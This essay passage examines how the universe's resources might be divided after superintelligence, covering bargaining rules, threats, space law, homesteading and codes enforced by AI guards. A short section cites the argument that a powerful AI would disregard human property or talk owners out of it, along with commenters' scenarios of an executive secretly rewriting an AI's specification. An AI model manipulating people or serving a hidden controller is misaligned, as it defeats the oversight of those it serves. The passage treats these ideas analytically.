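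He might still try if he thought her commitment was weak. Suppose he insists on 67.5 galaxies, and the talks collapse if she says no. If she gives in, he gains 17.5 galaxies. If she doesn't, he loses the 50 he would otherwise have had and another 5 because of his threat. The attempt is worth making only if he thinks she is at least 76 per cent likely to give in.

Now suppose they have already divided the galaxies equally, and he threatens her to get 17.5 of hers. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses only 5, so a 22 per cent chance of success is enough to make the threat worth making. A division that doesn't protect people afterwards may therefore invite more threats than the bargaining over it did.

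Commitments can backfire because both parties can make them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because a sensible opponent will swerve. But if both drivers do this, they crash. Nash's theory assumes that having fewer options never helps anyone. Diffractor thinks this is the assumption to give up, because it lets people benefit from inventing new harms.

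Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers, but not often enough for anyone to gain by making them. If Ana accepts Dan's demand three times in four, he can expect about 49.4 galaxies, slightly less than the 50 he could have had by being fair. She can expect about 14.4, much better than losing 40 by always refusing. The policy also reduces the damage when two people honestly disagree about what is fair. But if Dan makes the threat anyway, there is still a one-in-four chance that he ruins her settlements.

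### Taking turns at the advantage

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a bargaining solution that tries to make some threats worthless. It works roughly as follows when there are two people who can pay each other:

1. A coin toss decides who has the initiative.
2. The person with the initiative chooses an action, expecting the other to do whatever is then best for themselves.
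3. They work out the least they could pay the other person to produce the largest total instead, and claim everything above that.
4. The other person gets whatever else the two could produce by cooperating fully.
5. Each person's final share is the average of what they would get with and without the initiative.

When there is no threat, whoever has the initiative can claim all 100 galaxies, because the other person gets none without a deal. On average, each gets 50. Now suppose Dan has the initiative and ruins Ana's settlements. She is 40 worse off without a deal, so she would settle for 40 less. But the destruction also reduces their combined total by 45, so the most he could claim falls from 100 to 95. He does better by leaving her settlements alone, and the division remains equal.

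This protects people against harms that would happen whatever they did. It protects Ana less if Dan can threaten to ruin the settlements unless she hands over everything she has. If he values the settlements as much as she does, and she could give them to him, this threat raises the value of his share from 50 galaxies to 70. Threatening a harm a hundred times worse would bring him no more, because his gain depends on what he can take, not on how much he can hurt her. If both sides perfected threats of this kind, the result would be about as good for each as tossing a coin for everything.

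The ROSE value also changes the division when nobody makes a threat. In the earlier case where Ana's value is linear and Ben's is the square root of his share, it gives Ana about 56 per cent of the universe and Ben 44 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for Ben under Nash's rule. Ben's greater fear of ending up with nothing lowers his share less under the ROSE value, because making the fallback worse changes nothing unless it increases what the other person could demand. In some other cases the method allows several answers, so people would still have to bargain over which one to use. With eight billion people, it would have to average over every possible order of taking turns, and a computer could only estimate that average from a sample of the orders.

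### A harmless target

Even if threats work, people can try to reduce the harm done when a threat fails and is carried out. Tobias Baumann proposed a way to do this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Ana would have an AI negotiate for her, and would make it care about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of platinum spheres of one exact size, as much as it cares about protecting her settlements. Dan could then threaten to make the spheres instead of threatening the settlements. If the talks failed and he carried out his threat, her settlements would be unharmed.

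Ana's AI has to give up as much to prevent the spheres as it would to save the settlements, or Dan will go back to threatening the settlements. Ana therefore still gets 32.5 galaxies if they reach a deal. If they don't, her outcome improves from −40 to zero.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. People give their representatives new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as the old ones would have, however the original negotiation would have gone. Nobody has to predict whether the representatives would have made a deal, or agree on what a fair deal would be. Ana and Dan's arrangement fits this description if the AIs bargain over spheres exactly as they would have bargained over settlements.

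That condition is hard to meet. Dan must believe that the spheres matter to Ana's AI, and making them must use no more of his resources than ruining the settlements would. He might also threaten both. And some people who would never threaten torture might be willing to threaten to make platinum spheres. There could then be more threats even as each one became less harmful, which Eve, at least, would probably accept.

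### Could an AI ignore threats?

An AI that worked from people's extrapolated volitions might seem to avoid the problem of threats. It could work out what Ana and Dan want and calculate a division without simulating a negotiation between them. If it used an equal-budget auction, for example, it wouldn't need to know what Dan would do if talks failed. It could also use Nash's rule with equal shares as the fallback.

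Threats could still affect the division through people's wishes. If Dan has already trained himself to want Ana's settlements ruined, the AI will find that wish when it studies his mind. It could examine why he acquired the wish and discount any he adopted to gain an advantage. Or it could use people's values as they stood before anyone knew there would be a division. Either would help, but many ordinary values also come partly from competition. For example, a person may want to be feared because being feared once protected their family.

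The extrapolated people may also make threats. More knowledge and longer thought would make Dan better at finding them. Whether he would still want to make them depends on what kind of person he wishes to be, and some people may admire ruthlessness.

Leaving threats out of the calculation doesn't stop anyone from carrying them out. If Dan controls enough ships, he can ruin the settlements whatever the AI thinks about his reasons. An AI with much more power than everyone else could stop him, but it would have to predict what he might do. It can use those predictions to guard against attacks, but keep them out of the division. If it met a rival of similar strength, perhaps an AI built by another civilization, this policy would carry the same risk as Ana's refusal to give in.

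### Threats and refusals

All of these defences, except perhaps the platinum spheres, require some way to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade. Suppose Dan owns the only ships and won't carry Ana's settlers unless she gives him a third of her galaxies. She couldn't go anywhere without him, so he seems to be offering her something, even if he asks a lot for it. If Ana had her own ships and Dan said he would shoot them down unless she gave him the same share, he would be threatening her. Yet in both cases, she reaches her galaxies only if she gives him a third of them.

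One test is whether Dan would do the same thing if Ana had no way to respond. He would probably still keep his ships for his own use, but he would have no reason to waste missiles on hers. The test requires knowing what he would have done, but not a theory of who deserves what. It gives odd results when he bought every ship only so that she would need him.

It also misses harms that are profitable in themselves. If Dan wants Ana's settlements for their metal, he would take them whether or not she could respond. His demand for payment to stay away then counts as a fair trade, in which she compensates him for giving up a plan. To call it extortion, a designer has to say that the settlements belong to Ana. As Treutlein observes, the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome is taken as the default.

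When groups can threaten to leave, Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a group could get alone as a minimum that any agreement must give it, but they don't subtract that amount before measuring each person's gain. Suppose three people are dividing 90 galaxies, and two of them could get 50 between them without the third. An equal split gives those two 60, so their ability to leave doesn't change the division. If they could get 70, they would receive 35 each and the third person 20. This rule gives people credit for what they could do on their own without rewarding them for hurting anyone. But someone still has to decide which galaxies the pair may take if they leave.

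If a designer starts from equal shares, withholding one's own share counts as a refusal, and damaging someone else's counts as a threat. Dan can reject this distinction if he thinks the starting point is unfair. He might see a rule that gives Ana half of the galaxies as itself a threat, since he must accept her ownership or face whoever enforces it.

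## Claims by those who get there first

A person can also improve their bargaining position without damaging anything that belongs to someone else, by taking galaxies before anybody owns them. Suppose Ana and Dan are dividing 100 galaxies, and both value galaxies linearly. If neither gets anything without a deal, they take 50 each. But if Ana has ships ready and could hold 40 whatever happens, while Dan could hold none, they have only the other 60 to bargain over. Splitting that surplus equally gives them 30 each, so Ana ends up with 70 and Dan with 30.

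A first-mover claim rests on having seized, bought or reached resources before others could. Ana might reach the galaxies first, or be rich when claims to them go on sale. She might control the AI that divides them. Or she might announce, before Dan commits to anything, that she will accept nothing less than 70 galaxies, and make it impossible for herself to back down.

Wealth is the easiest of these advantages to remove, because an auction can use newly issued tokens instead of existing money. If it uses existing money, owners of AI companies will probably be among the biggest winners. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal to let the public buy shares in such companies, objected that it would reward founders and early investors with extra ownership of the universe when, in the commenter's view, they had made a catastrophe more likely.

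### Outgrowing everyone else

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion. Humanity uses about a ten-thousandth of what reaches Earth. An economy that ran on sunlight could therefore grow some ten thousand times larger on Earth, then by a further factor of two billion if it spread around the Sun. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever grabs unowned resources in space first could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

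The usual picture is a swarm of solar collectors, built from asteroids or Mercury by machines that use the collected energy to make more machines. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that taking Mercury apart this way would take about 31 years, with 99 per cent of the material coming in the last four. Faster machines would need much less time. A billion-kilogram factory that doubled in mass every month would be as heavy as Mercury in about four years.

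With growth like this, a small head start can produce an enormous lead. If two companies both double in size every year and one starts a year late, the first is always twice as big. Once they are together using all the sunlight, the first has two-thirds of it and the second has one-third. If they double every month, a year's head start makes the first company about four thousand times bigger. By one rough estimate, a company that spent $500 million on its first collectors would have 80 times as many after four years of growth, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match it.

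A faster growth rate has the same effect as an earlier start. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, America's economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and America could crush China.

The estimates assume that the second company does nothing while the first one builds, which is hard to believe. If a year is worth that much, nobody who has the machines will wait a year to switch them on. Building the swarm in secret would also be difficult, since most of the technology doesn't exist yet and developing it might take a bigger effort than the Apollo programme. Self-copying machines would work on Earth too, so one country might be far ahead of the rest before anyone had launched a collector. The first to build might still lose the sunlight, because a latecomer with more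 heat-resistant materials could build closer to the Sun and block the light to everyone else's collectors.

A head start matters much less for distant galaxies. A ship that leaves a hundred years late for a galaxy ten billion light years away can still get there first if it is faster by about one part in a hundred million. People might therefore spend vast amounts of energy on tiny gains in speed. Forethought considers it unclear how much energy anyone could usefully spend this way, but in the worst case the race would use up much of what the racers hoped to win. The race would also favour people who want galaxies for the sake of having them, since they would mind the waste least.

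### What space law leaves open

The main law on claims in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for supervising their companies in space. No country can declare an asteroid its territory, and most lawyers infer that no country can give a company ownership of one either.

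The treaty does not address material that someone digs up and takes away. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which covers the whole solar system apart from Earth, was meant to deal with this. It treats the Moon and its resources as the common heritage of mankind, forbids anyone to own resources still in the ground, and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. Few countries joined. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024 and left 17 members, none of which has launched a person into space on its own.

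A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. More than 50 countries have now signed the Accords, but China and Russia have not. The Accords also provide for temporary safety zones around each operation, which could become permanent in practice. A United Nations working group is due to finish drafting principles on space resources in 2027.

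This lets whoever arrives first take a great deal. Under American law, a company that dug up a whole asteroid would own all the material it extracted, even though it never owned the asteroid itself. No rule limits how much sunlight anyone may collect. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice.

The treaty is also an obstacle for people who want equal shares. If governments can't appropriate galaxies, they probably can't hand out deeds to them, so something like Drexler's Inheritance Day would need a new treaty. *Space governance*, by 80,000 Hours, argues that early work on such rules could make it less likely that a future in space goes irreversibly wrong, but that it is less clear how to make an important difference there than in the areas 80,000 Hours recommends most.

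### The case for homesteading

Someone who got there first might answer that they have earned what they hold. John Locke gave the classic version of this argument in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke thought that the earth belongs to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own labour. When people pick apples or plough a field, they mix their labour with something nobody owned and make it theirs. He argued that they don't need everyone's permission, because people would have starved waiting for it. But they must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers now call the Lockean proviso, and they mustn't take more than they can use before it spoils.

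Homesteading also has practical advantages. It gives galaxies to people who will use them, and it needs no central office to allocate them. Finney thought its greatest strength was that it tends to enforce itself, because homesteaders live on the spot and can notice and deal with trespassers, which an owner on Earth can't do. He pictured settlers turning asteroids into well-defended fortresses while deeds held on Earth became worthless. He conceded that rewarding homesteaders could start a terrible race between replicators, the self-copying machines that worried Drexler, but he thought the race might happen anyway.

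Finney's argument shows that settlers may be able to keep what they take. Locke's argument that people come to own what they work on was meant to show that they also deserve it, but it fits self-copying machines badly. Launching a replicator takes a person little work, and the machine then reworks a billion galaxies. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Locke's theory doesn't give a clear answer. If ownership depends on labour, the patch seems about right, so Ana could hardly claim a galaxy by landing on one of its moons.

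### Enough and as good

Locke compared taking land to drinking from a river, which leaves a whole river for everybody else. The comparison works well if Ana takes one galaxy out of 20 billion, but it fails once people's claims add up to everything there is.

Nozick showed that the proviso, read strictly, rules out permanent ownership of anything that will eventually run out. Suppose people claim galaxies one after another until none are left, and then Zoe arrives. Whoever claimed the last galaxy broke the proviso by leaving her without enough. The person just before also broke it, by leaving the next person nothing they could rightfully take. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

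On Earth, latecomers can catch up by working for landowners and saving, or by inventing something the landowners want. Latecomers in space may have neither option. If machines do all the work better than they can, they can't earn enough to buy a galaxy, and a ship that leaves a year late at the same speed stays a year behind.

One way to make the proviso workable is to let each person take only as much as would leave the same amount for everyone else. Each person would then get 2.4 galaxies, the same as under an equal division. First arrivals could choose which galaxies they wanted but couldn't take more than anyone else.

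Nozick preferred a weaker condition, that a claim must not leave others worse off than they would be if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use. The owner of a fast replicator could satisfy it while taking almost everything, because most people would never have visited those galaxies and would lose nothing they had. Dan couldn't complain that he would have claimed a galaxy himself a day later, because losing the chance to own something doesn't count as being made worse off. Chloe has a better case, because she valued the remote galaxies being wild, even though she would never have visited them, and settlers take that away from her. Ana would owe her compensation, and a few untouched galaxies might be enough.

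The proviso does little to protect latecomers unless it requires something close to equal shares. Anyone who finds that requirement too strong has to explain why arriving first should matter so much when nobody is at fault for arriving later.

### Whether any claim would survive

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* raises a more basic objection to early claims, which is that property lasts only as long as someone with enough power upholds it. The Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. An AI vastly more capable than people would have no more reason to respect a human deed than people have to respect a dog's claim to a tree it has marked, and if it did respect deeds, it could talk their owners into signing them away. If one man had aligned such an AI to himself, he would hardly resign because his company's board had the legal right to dismiss him. The essay adds that an AI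 that really cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote *Introducing Plan A*, agreed in the comments that if AI turns against people, nobody gets anything. But he thought property might survive if companies succeed in their current efforts to train AI to follow a written specification that tells it to help its users, obey the law and defer to some kind of board. Such AIs would preserve existing institutions, partly because the people in charge are rich and like those institutions, and partly because nobody would have time to replace them.

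Alexander also doubted that a chief executive could secretly make the AI serve him. The executive would have to replace the company's safety researchers with loyal, highly skilled people, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone telling the government.

Other commenters found this too hopeful. One suggested that the executive wouldn't need to retrain anything if he could change the official text of the specification at the last moment. Another pointed out that a whole company might agree to cheat the rest of the world even if no single person could cheat the company. Major technological changes have also often let a new elite push out the old one.

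Alexander presents the survival of property as only one of many possibilities, and he makes a reasonable case that courts and money could outlast the arrival of superintelligence. That falls far short of showing that a deed could hold for ten billion years. If the essay is right, early movers would still have an advantage, but it would come almost entirely from controlling the AI rather than from owning ships or shares. In the example with 100 galaxies, Ana's fallback would be all 100, so she would have nothing to gain from bargaining with Dan.

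### Committing first

The remaining advantage comes from making a commitment first, which requires no ships, money or AI. If neither Ana nor Dan gets anything without a deal, and Ana irrevocably commits herself to accepting no less than 80 of the 100 galaxies, Dan does better by taking 20 than by refusing. Ana doesn't have to threaten to damage anything of Dan's. Thomas Schelling analysed this tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

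As in Chicken, however, Dan can do the same, and if they both demand 80, they both get nothing. Suppose each has to decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done, and they split the galaxies equally if neither commits. If they are in the same position, the stable outcome is for each to commit with a probability of 60 per cent. Committing and holding back are then both worth 32 galaxies on average, so neither can do better by changing course. Each would have had 50 if commitments were impossible. More than a third of the time, they both commit and get nothing.

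Daniel Kokotajlo described a further danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Whoever commits first gains, so people have a reason to commit before they have thought it through. This gets worse when the parties can predict each other. If Dan is clever enough to foresee that Ana will bind herself without considering his reaction, he does best by giving in. Ana then gains from her stubbornness, and Dan loses because he could predict it. Two very capable AIs could each see this and rush into demands that either would have rejected after a little more thought.

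Such a vow makes no difference to an auction or an equal split, but it works as well as ever when people bargain freely and nobody can impose a result.

### Competing for position

If people expect power to decide the division, they may compete for position instead of reducing risk, as the AI Futures Project fears. This would be especially damaging to the project's own plan, in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, because people would be reluctant to wait ten years if each of them thought the winner would get the universe.

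Suppose Ana and Dan each run an AI company and have 100 galaxies to divide between them. If both are careful, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Each company that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to that risk. If the division follows power and only one of them cuts corners, that person gets 70 galaxies and the other gets 30. The table gives the average number of galaxies each would get.

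| | Division follows power | Half each, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 45 each | 45 each |
| Only Ana cuts corners | Ana 56, Dan 24 | 40 each |
| Both cut corners | 35 each | 35 each |

When the division follows power, Ana and Dan each do better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. They end up with 35 each, when they could have had 45 each if both had been careful. If they know that each will get half, cutting corners only increases the risk, so neither has a reason to do it.

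The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that both value galaxies linearly. Ben, by contrast, would rather reduce the risk, because he is almost as happy with 30 galaxies as with 70. He would join the race only if he was afraid of getting nothing. A guarantee of even one or two galaxies would remove most of that fear, but it would do little to restrain Ana.

Critics of *AI 2040* agree with the argument but use it to criticize the plan. If rich people can buy up other people's galaxies, as they do in the epilogue, then everyone has a reason to get as rich as possible while they still can, and to fight any safety rule that delays their gains. The critics think this is already happening, and point to jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass". The jokes are weak evidence, since people had many other reasons to want to get rich from AI.

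*On Owning Galaxies* complicates both sides' arguments. People convinced that their shares will be worthless after superintelligence have less reason to accumulate them, but more reason to seek control of the AI. A promise of equal shares discourages the race only if people believe that someone will be able to keep that promise.

### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

The best time to make such a promise may be while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a case in which the United States and China each believe they have a 50 per cent chance of dominating the world. If both are cautious about large losses, both may prefer an agreement to share. For a country whose utility is the square root of its share, a guaranteed half gives a utility of about 0.71, compared with an expected utility of 0.5 from a coin toss for everything.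 Once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing, so the agreement has to be made beforehand and has to bind the winner.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists reaching agreements to share power as one of the few problems that people can't leave for a future superintelligence to solve, because somebody may already control the superintelligence by the time it exists.

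Countries may disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and values its share linearly, each will demand at least 70 per cent and no deal is possible. Caution helps here too, because a country with square-root utility would accept a guaranteed 49 per cent in place of a 70 per cent chance of everything. Two cautious but overconfident countries could therefore still agree on half each.

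Early agreements have a drawback whatever the odds. They give permanent shares to whoever is in power at the signing, and some of those people may be dictators. A government given a share in proportion to its population could end up ruling vast numbers of people for as long as the stars last. Giving shares to individuals would avoid this in principle, but a dictator who signed on behalf of a billion people might keep their shares.

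### Four galaxies a year

People could also put off the question. Forethought lists delaying decisions about space governance among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The obvious drawback is that more galaxies become unreachable while people deliberate. Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The edge of that region is 16.5 billion light years away and comes closer by about one light year every year, so the volume inside it shrinks by about three times the percentage that the distance does.

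Each year of delay would lose about four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. A person with an equal share would lose between 24 and 2,400 stars a year out of at least 120 billion. A century of delay would lose 400 galaxies, so by Ana's values it would be worth it if it reduced the chance of losing everything by one in 50 million. *Introducing Plan A* also accepts a long delay. If the AIs of 2040 say they need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, Alexander would give them that time.

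The harder problem is that bargaining power can shift during the delay. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, ten years of waiting would leave China in a far worse bargaining position. A country that is falling behind has no reason to accept a delay unless the later division won't depend on how much each country has grown in the meantime. The country in front may refuse those terms because it would do better by carrying on.

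A pause also needs its own fallback in case talks fail. If the pause then ends, everyone will use it to get their ships ready. If it continues until everyone agrees, Chloe again gets her way by refusing.

The *AI 2040* supplement suggests releasing resources in stages, which makes it less important to be ahead on any particular day. But whoever does well in the first round can use what they won to get ahead in the second, perhaps by enlarging their own mind. Later rounds would have to correct for that advantage or divide resources equally, regardless of strength.

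All these remedies fail if somebody can launch a ship and keep what it finds. The superintelligent guard that Forethought would put on every ship partly addresses this problem. Each guard would stop new ships from leaving its colony without a copy of the guard on board, and would enforce limits on wasteful racing. It would also answer Finney's objection, because the remote owner would have a representative there. Forethought accepts that designing the guards might delay settlement.

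A fault that all the guards shared could be catastrophic everywhere at once. Using several designs would reduce this risk, but each extra design adds another chance that one is flawed, and one lawless star system might do enormous damage. Whoever wrote the guards' rules would also have the biggest first-mover advantage. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a short list of rules.

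## Values that concern what happens in other people's shares

Eve would get almost nothing from any of the divisions described so far. She wants there to be no suffering anywhere, and an equal share lets her prevent it in only 2.4 of 20 billion galaxies. Suppose she scores outcomes out of 100, by the percentage of galaxies that are free of suffering. If all the other owners allow suffering, her share gives her about a hundred-millionth of a point, while Ben gets 99.6 points from a share of the same size. An auction would hardly help Eve, since it might get her 4.3 remote galaxies instead of 2.4.

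Division works for Ben because he doesn't mind what other people do with their galaxies. Eve cares almost entirely about spillovers, which occur when what one person does inside their own share makes things better or worse by someone else's values. If an owner runs a torture chamber so far away that no news of it can ever reach her, things are still worse by her values, because she wants the torture not to happen.

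Spillovers can also be good. Ana values flourishing lives in anyone's galaxies, so she gains whenever Dan's settlers do well.

### One arena and two owners

Taking into account people's values about each other's shares can conflict with letting owners decide for themselves. Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this conflict can arise even when everyone agrees about which of two outcomes is better. In his example, the choice is whether a prude, a lewd person or no one reads a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

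A similar case can arise with galaxies. Grace and Frank own one each, and there is only enough of some rare material for one arena, where robots that feel nothing would act out bloody battles. Grace finds the idea degrading. If there has to be an arena, she would rather have it in her own galaxy, where nobody would watch, than in Frank's, where he would enjoy it. Frank would like to have the arena, but he would be even happier if Grace had it, because he thinks it would make her less solemn.

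| | Grace | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No arena | Arena in Grace's galaxy |
| Middle | Arena in Grace's galaxy | Arena in Frank's galaxy |
| Worst | Arena in Frank's galaxy | No arena |

If owners decide what happens in their own shares, Frank can choose an arena in his galaxy over no arena, and Grace can choose no arena over one in hers. To respect both choices, the designer must rank an arena in Frank's galaxy first, no arena second, and an arena in Grace's galaxy last. But both owners would rather have the arena in Grace's galaxy than in Frank's. Any option the designer picks will either override an owner's choice or reject an alternative that both owners prefer.

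Many critics replied that people can sign away their rights. Grace could promise to build the arena if Frank promises not to, and both would be happy with the deal. But someone would have to make sure Grace kept her promise, since she would still prefer no arena.

The conflict arises only when people have preferences about each other's affairs. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung found the same kind of conflict when people may describe the same events differently. For example, Grace might call the battles a degrading spectacle, while Frank might call them a history lesson. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's choices. A designer who can't wait for that could leave some preferences out of the calculation.

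### Which wishes should count

Economists and philosophers call this laundering preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) considers it separately for several kinds of preference, including moral and antisocial ones. Enough laundering keeps people's prejudices from affecting the division, but too much may also exclude their moral preferences.

Dworkin, who devised the clamshell auction, gave a reason for laundering preferences in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). He imagined a society that weighs everyone's preferences equally and tries to satisfy as many as possible. Many people there love Sarah so much that they want her preferences to count twice. If the society counts their wish, Sarah gets much more than other people, about as she would if the rules openly gave her preferences double weight.

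Dworkin also considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. The society can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like children's games, but not about the Nazi's wish, because it weighs preferences equally on the ground that nobody is entitled to more than anyone else, which the Nazi denies. Dworkin concluded that people have a right to "moral independence", meaning that nobody should get less, or be less free, because others think their way of life is ignoble. This right would protect Frank's arena from Grace, and it would protect Chloe's wilderness from a majority who thought it a waste.

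The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring such preferences fails to treat the people who hold them as equals. Dworkin answered that preferences differ from votes, because someone who votes for Sarah has used up their vote, while someone who reports an extra preference keeps all their others and gains influence. Eve is an extreme case. If every wish counted, she would have a say in 20 billion galaxies, and Ben in two or three.

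The economist John Harsanyi would have excluded less. He wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, which is close to extrapolated volition. But he would have left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survived reflection. He thought moral obligations to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. Eve's wish comes from sympathy, so Harsanyi would still count it.

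Dworkin's rule seems to exclude Eve's concern about torture, since it is a wish about what other people do on their own property. Eve would say that her concern is a moral view, not meddling. She thinks that torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and that it would be just as wrong if she didn't mind it.

Dworkin's argument is compatible with this answer. He objected to treating a view's popularity as evidence that it is just, not to people campaigning for what they think is just. In the 1960s, some heterosexuals campaigned to repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships, and Dworkin thought their case would have been just as strong if hardly any other heterosexuals had agreed. Similarly, a designer can ignore how Eve feels about a torture chamber and still forbid it for the victim's sake. Frank's robots have no feelings, so his arena has no victim, and the only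 objection to it is Grace's disgust.

This distinction depends on a moral judgement. Suppose Chloe wants other people's galaxies left wild as well as her own. An empty galaxy contains nobody who could object to settlers, so her wish looks like Grace's. But she may sincerely believe that destroying a wilderness is wrong even if nobody suffers. To forbid torture while allowing settlement, the designer has to decide that minds, unlike empty places, can be wronged. Most people would probably agree with that judgement, but Chloe would have to live with it even if she didn't.

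### A minimum code for owners

A short code that bound every owner could protect victims wherever they lived. If it banned torture and slavery, Eve would get much of what she wants, and Ben would lose nothing he cares about. The difficulty is defining "torture" and "slavery".

A ban on all suffering would forbid grief, hard training and probably any recognisable human life, while a ban on only enormous amounts would allow too much. If every galaxy held one torture victim, each owner would be responsible for only a few, but there would be 20 billion victims in total, more than twice the number of people now alive.

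Nobody knows which computer programs can suffer. Rules that protected only humans would leave out the minds that are easiest to create in huge numbers, but rules that protected everything that could conceivably have feelings might forbid a lot of ordinary computing. Slavery is also hard to define when an owner can build an AI that enjoys serving them, since some people would call that AI a happy slave.

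If animals lived in one of Chloe's galaxies, some would starve and others would be eaten alive. Eve would want someone to intervene, but Chloe wants the galaxy left as it is. A code could forbid only the suffering that owners cause, which would satisfy Chloe. It would also need to stop an owner from stocking a million planets with wild animals and blaming nature for their suffering.

Forethought suggests a code that would only require owners to respect each other's property, avoid anything that might destroy the universe, and not create astronomical amounts of suffering. The second requirement covers physical disasters that may not be possible, such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble spreading at the speed of light would destroy every particle it reached.

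Forethought accepts that a code could end moral progress if it forbids too much and is hard to change. It also accepts that people will find ways around a code if it forbids too little, and may rewrite it to suit themselves if it is too easy to change. Forethought would settle the final version only after careful reflection.

Changing the code later would be difficult anyway. Forethought suggests that a new prohibition would take effect in every star system if everyone voted for it. But people in most galaxies could never send a vote back to Earth, and a change announced a million years from now would never reach about 4 million of the most distant galaxies. The code would therefore need to be close to final before ships left for those galaxies.

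### Watching every star

Someone also has to enforce the code. Forethought would use the superintelligent guard on every ship, adapting a passing suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement for protecting property. Punishing owners afterwards would not work well over such distances. Neighbours in other galaxies might take millions of years to learn that something was wrong, and they would have little reason to spend resources on a rescue. If defending a star system is easier than attacking it, a rescue attempt might fail.

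Rare crimes would also happen many times. If one star system in a trillion became a place of mass torture, there would still be at least a billion such places.

The guard would need to watch large factories, check how people used their computers and control any new AI that might overpower it. Forethought admits that this would take extensive surveillance, which would be incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom or privacy. It would make the checks stricter for greater dangers, so that a few people might evade taxes but nobody could build a device to end the universe.

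Torture would be harder to police under this scheme. A weapon that threatened other galaxies might need a vast factory, which a guard could see, but a digital torture victim might need only a computer that used about 20 watts, as much as a human brain. To find every victim, the guard would have to look inside almost every computer, and wherever people lived as digital minds, it might have to read their private thoughts. A government could use the same tools to find dissidents. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with them, and relies on future AI systems whose limits people could prove.

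To limit the surveillance, Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Most people who ever live might be born after that point, in which case only a small fraction would live under surveillance. But as Forethought acknowledges, the guards would also no longer prevent torture. For Eve, this means that most people who ever live might go unprotected.

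### A dictator's part of the sky

A deal between governments might not include a code. In August 2026, one critic of plans like *AI 2040*'s worried that a binding deal to let China do whatever it wanted with its part of the universe could give a dictator unlimited power over as many as 10^52 future people. The critic thought this would be wrong even if those people had lives worth living, but accepted that a dictator might do nothing terrible with the territory and that preventing such a deal could be more dangerous than making it.

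Dividing the universe among individuals leaves a smaller version of the same problem, because everyone born in a share would live under its owner's rules. A ban on torture and slavery would not give them a vote, or even a way to leave. The code could also guarantee the right to leave, but that right would be of little use unless residents had access to a ship and someone elsewhere was willing to take them.

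A dictator with enough power to demand a territory might refuse those conditions. The other governments would then have to accept the deal or risk a fight. The people who would live under the dictator can't take part in the talks, because they don't exist yet.

### Paying owners to change their plans

Where no code applies, Eve can offer other owners something in return for avoiding suffering. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a vegetarian, Victoria, and her friend Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both believe the deal makes the world better, although they disagree about why.

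Eve's 2.4 galaxies are of little use to her except for trade. If avoiding suffering would reduce what other owners get from a galaxy by 1 per cent, she could compensate them for the change in 240 galaxies. That is a hundred times as many as she owns, but only one in 83 million of the reachable galaxies. If one person in a thousand shared her values and the loss were a tenth as large, together they could just compensate the other owners everywhere, though they would have to give up their whole shares.

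Eve would need to know that the owners she had paid were keeping their promises, which a guard could check, and that they wouldn't have done the same thing without payment. Ord calls this second requirement counterfactual trust and thinks that contract law can't provide it. Dan could falsely claim that he had been planning something cruel. He could also make such a plan so that Eve would pay him to drop it, which would be a form of the extortion discussed earlier.

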